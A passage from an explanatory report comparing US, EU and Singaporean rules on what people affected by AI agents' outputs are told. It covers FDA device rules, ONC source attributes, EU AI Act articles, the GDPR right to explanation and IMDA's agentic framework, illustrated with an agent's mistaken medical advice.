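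The test does not require anyone to inform the patient. If the agent sent its treatment advice directly to her, the software would count as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some low-risk products. Adding a clinician can therefore take the software out of device regulation without changing the message the patient receives.

A separate rule requires developers of health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about any predictive AI they include in it. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to the National Law Review. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a definition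 of predictive AI broad enough to include systems that learn from data and make recommendations.

Developers had to provide the source attributes by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the system's output, its intended uses, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the data for training and testing it. Clinicians must be able to reach this information in plain language, but a link to another page is enough. The California Attorney General (2026) compares the attributes to a nutrition label. Like a label, they describe the product in general, so they can't show whether something went wrong in a particular case. A clinician would learn what kind of data the developer trained the agent on, but not which notes it read about this patient.

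ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes removing these requirements entirely. The removal was still only a proposal in August 2026, and it would take effect on the date of a final rule, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness among the agency's reasons. That is plausible for a clinician answering one message. The attributes are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because it can use them to check whether the developer tested the system on patients like its own.

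### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits (Annex III), and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). An agent that sorts job applications would usually be high-risk, but one that drafts messages to patients might not be, unless it counts as a medical device.

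| Article | Who receives information | What they receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Instructions on its purpose, accuracy, risks and limits, and on interpreting its output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it | Same dates |
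| 26 | Workers, before an employer introduces the system, and people whom an Annex III system helps to make decisions about | Notice that the system is in use | Same dates |
| 50 | People who deal directly with an AI, and audiences of deepfakes and some published texts | Notice that AI is involved, by the first contact at the latest | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | People who believe that a decision based on an Annex III system harmed them, on request | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts |

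Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concern the system in general, though an overseer also has to be able to interpret a particular output. Article 26 deals more closely with individual runs, since it requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. But it doesn't entitle a job applicant to see those logs, only to be told that the employer uses a high-risk system.

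Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 50 does little for the patient with the sore knee, because she exchanges messages with her clinician, not directly with the agent, and a private message is not a published text. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* also lists a duty for providers of AI that generates synthetic content to mark the output so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the other duties in Article 50 were not delayed. A mark in a file's hidden data can disappear when someone copies the text, and a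 mark in the choice of words can weaken when someone edits it. Even a mark that survives shows only that AI generated the text.

Human review can also remove the duty to inform readers. Article 50 requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A California law that took effect in January 2025 similarly exempts clinical messages to patients from its AI notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Both exceptions rely on the reviewer to catch what the recipient would have wanted to know. In the ibuprofen case, the clinician reviewed the draft and missed the error.

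The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) offers recipients the most, entitling an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made the decision. A rejected applicant could ask what part the agent played and what the main reasons for the rejection were. The explanation covers only that one decision, and the article does not mention tool calls or the files the agent opened.

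It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it formally applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exception for older systems may limit the right further.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives some recipients a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated check had rated her credit poorly. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the rating, had not given her enough information, and an Austrian court asked the EU court what the company had to do to comply.

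The CJEU answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The explanation must be short and clear, and the Court suggested it could include how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a customer might learn that she would have passed if the company had used her current address, and she could then check which address it used.

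If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority rather than simply refuse. The court or authority then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure.

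Under this right, a person can learn the data and method behind a particular decision, which a general description of the software would not give them, but they aren't guaranteed a list of the agent's actions. They have to ask, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. The right mainly covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't cover a message that a clinician edited and sent.

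A decision can still count as automated when a human is involved. In 2023 the Court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's rankings of job candidates if a recruiter accepts nearly all of them.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. As of August 2026, they were still under negotiation and not law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

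### Singapore's framework for agents

The American and European rules cover AI in general or particular uses of it, while Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026) advises organisations to tell people at the point of interaction that they are dealing with an agent. Organisations should also tell them which actions and decisions the agent may take, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if it malfunctions or they disagree with a decision. The framework also advises training employees who use agents in their own work, including on common errors.

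The contact person is useful to recipients, who can't correct a run themselves. But most of the list describes what the agent may do, not what it did this time. IMDA also suggests telling users that they are responsible for double-checking all the information an agent provides. The patient could check a general statement about ibuprofen, but without the March note she can't check how the agent concluded that she takes a blood thinner.

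In one of the framework's case studies, Workday, which makes software for managing staff, uses an agent to help screen job candidates. Each recommendation comes with an explanation of that particular run, listing the data the agent considered, the main factors, and any uncertainties or risks, although it may leave out part of what influenced the agent. The case study describes these explanations as help for the people who review the recommendations and does not mention giving them to candidates. If the agent misread a date and counted two years of work as a gap, the candidate could spot the mistake at once, but the explanation would go to the recruiter.
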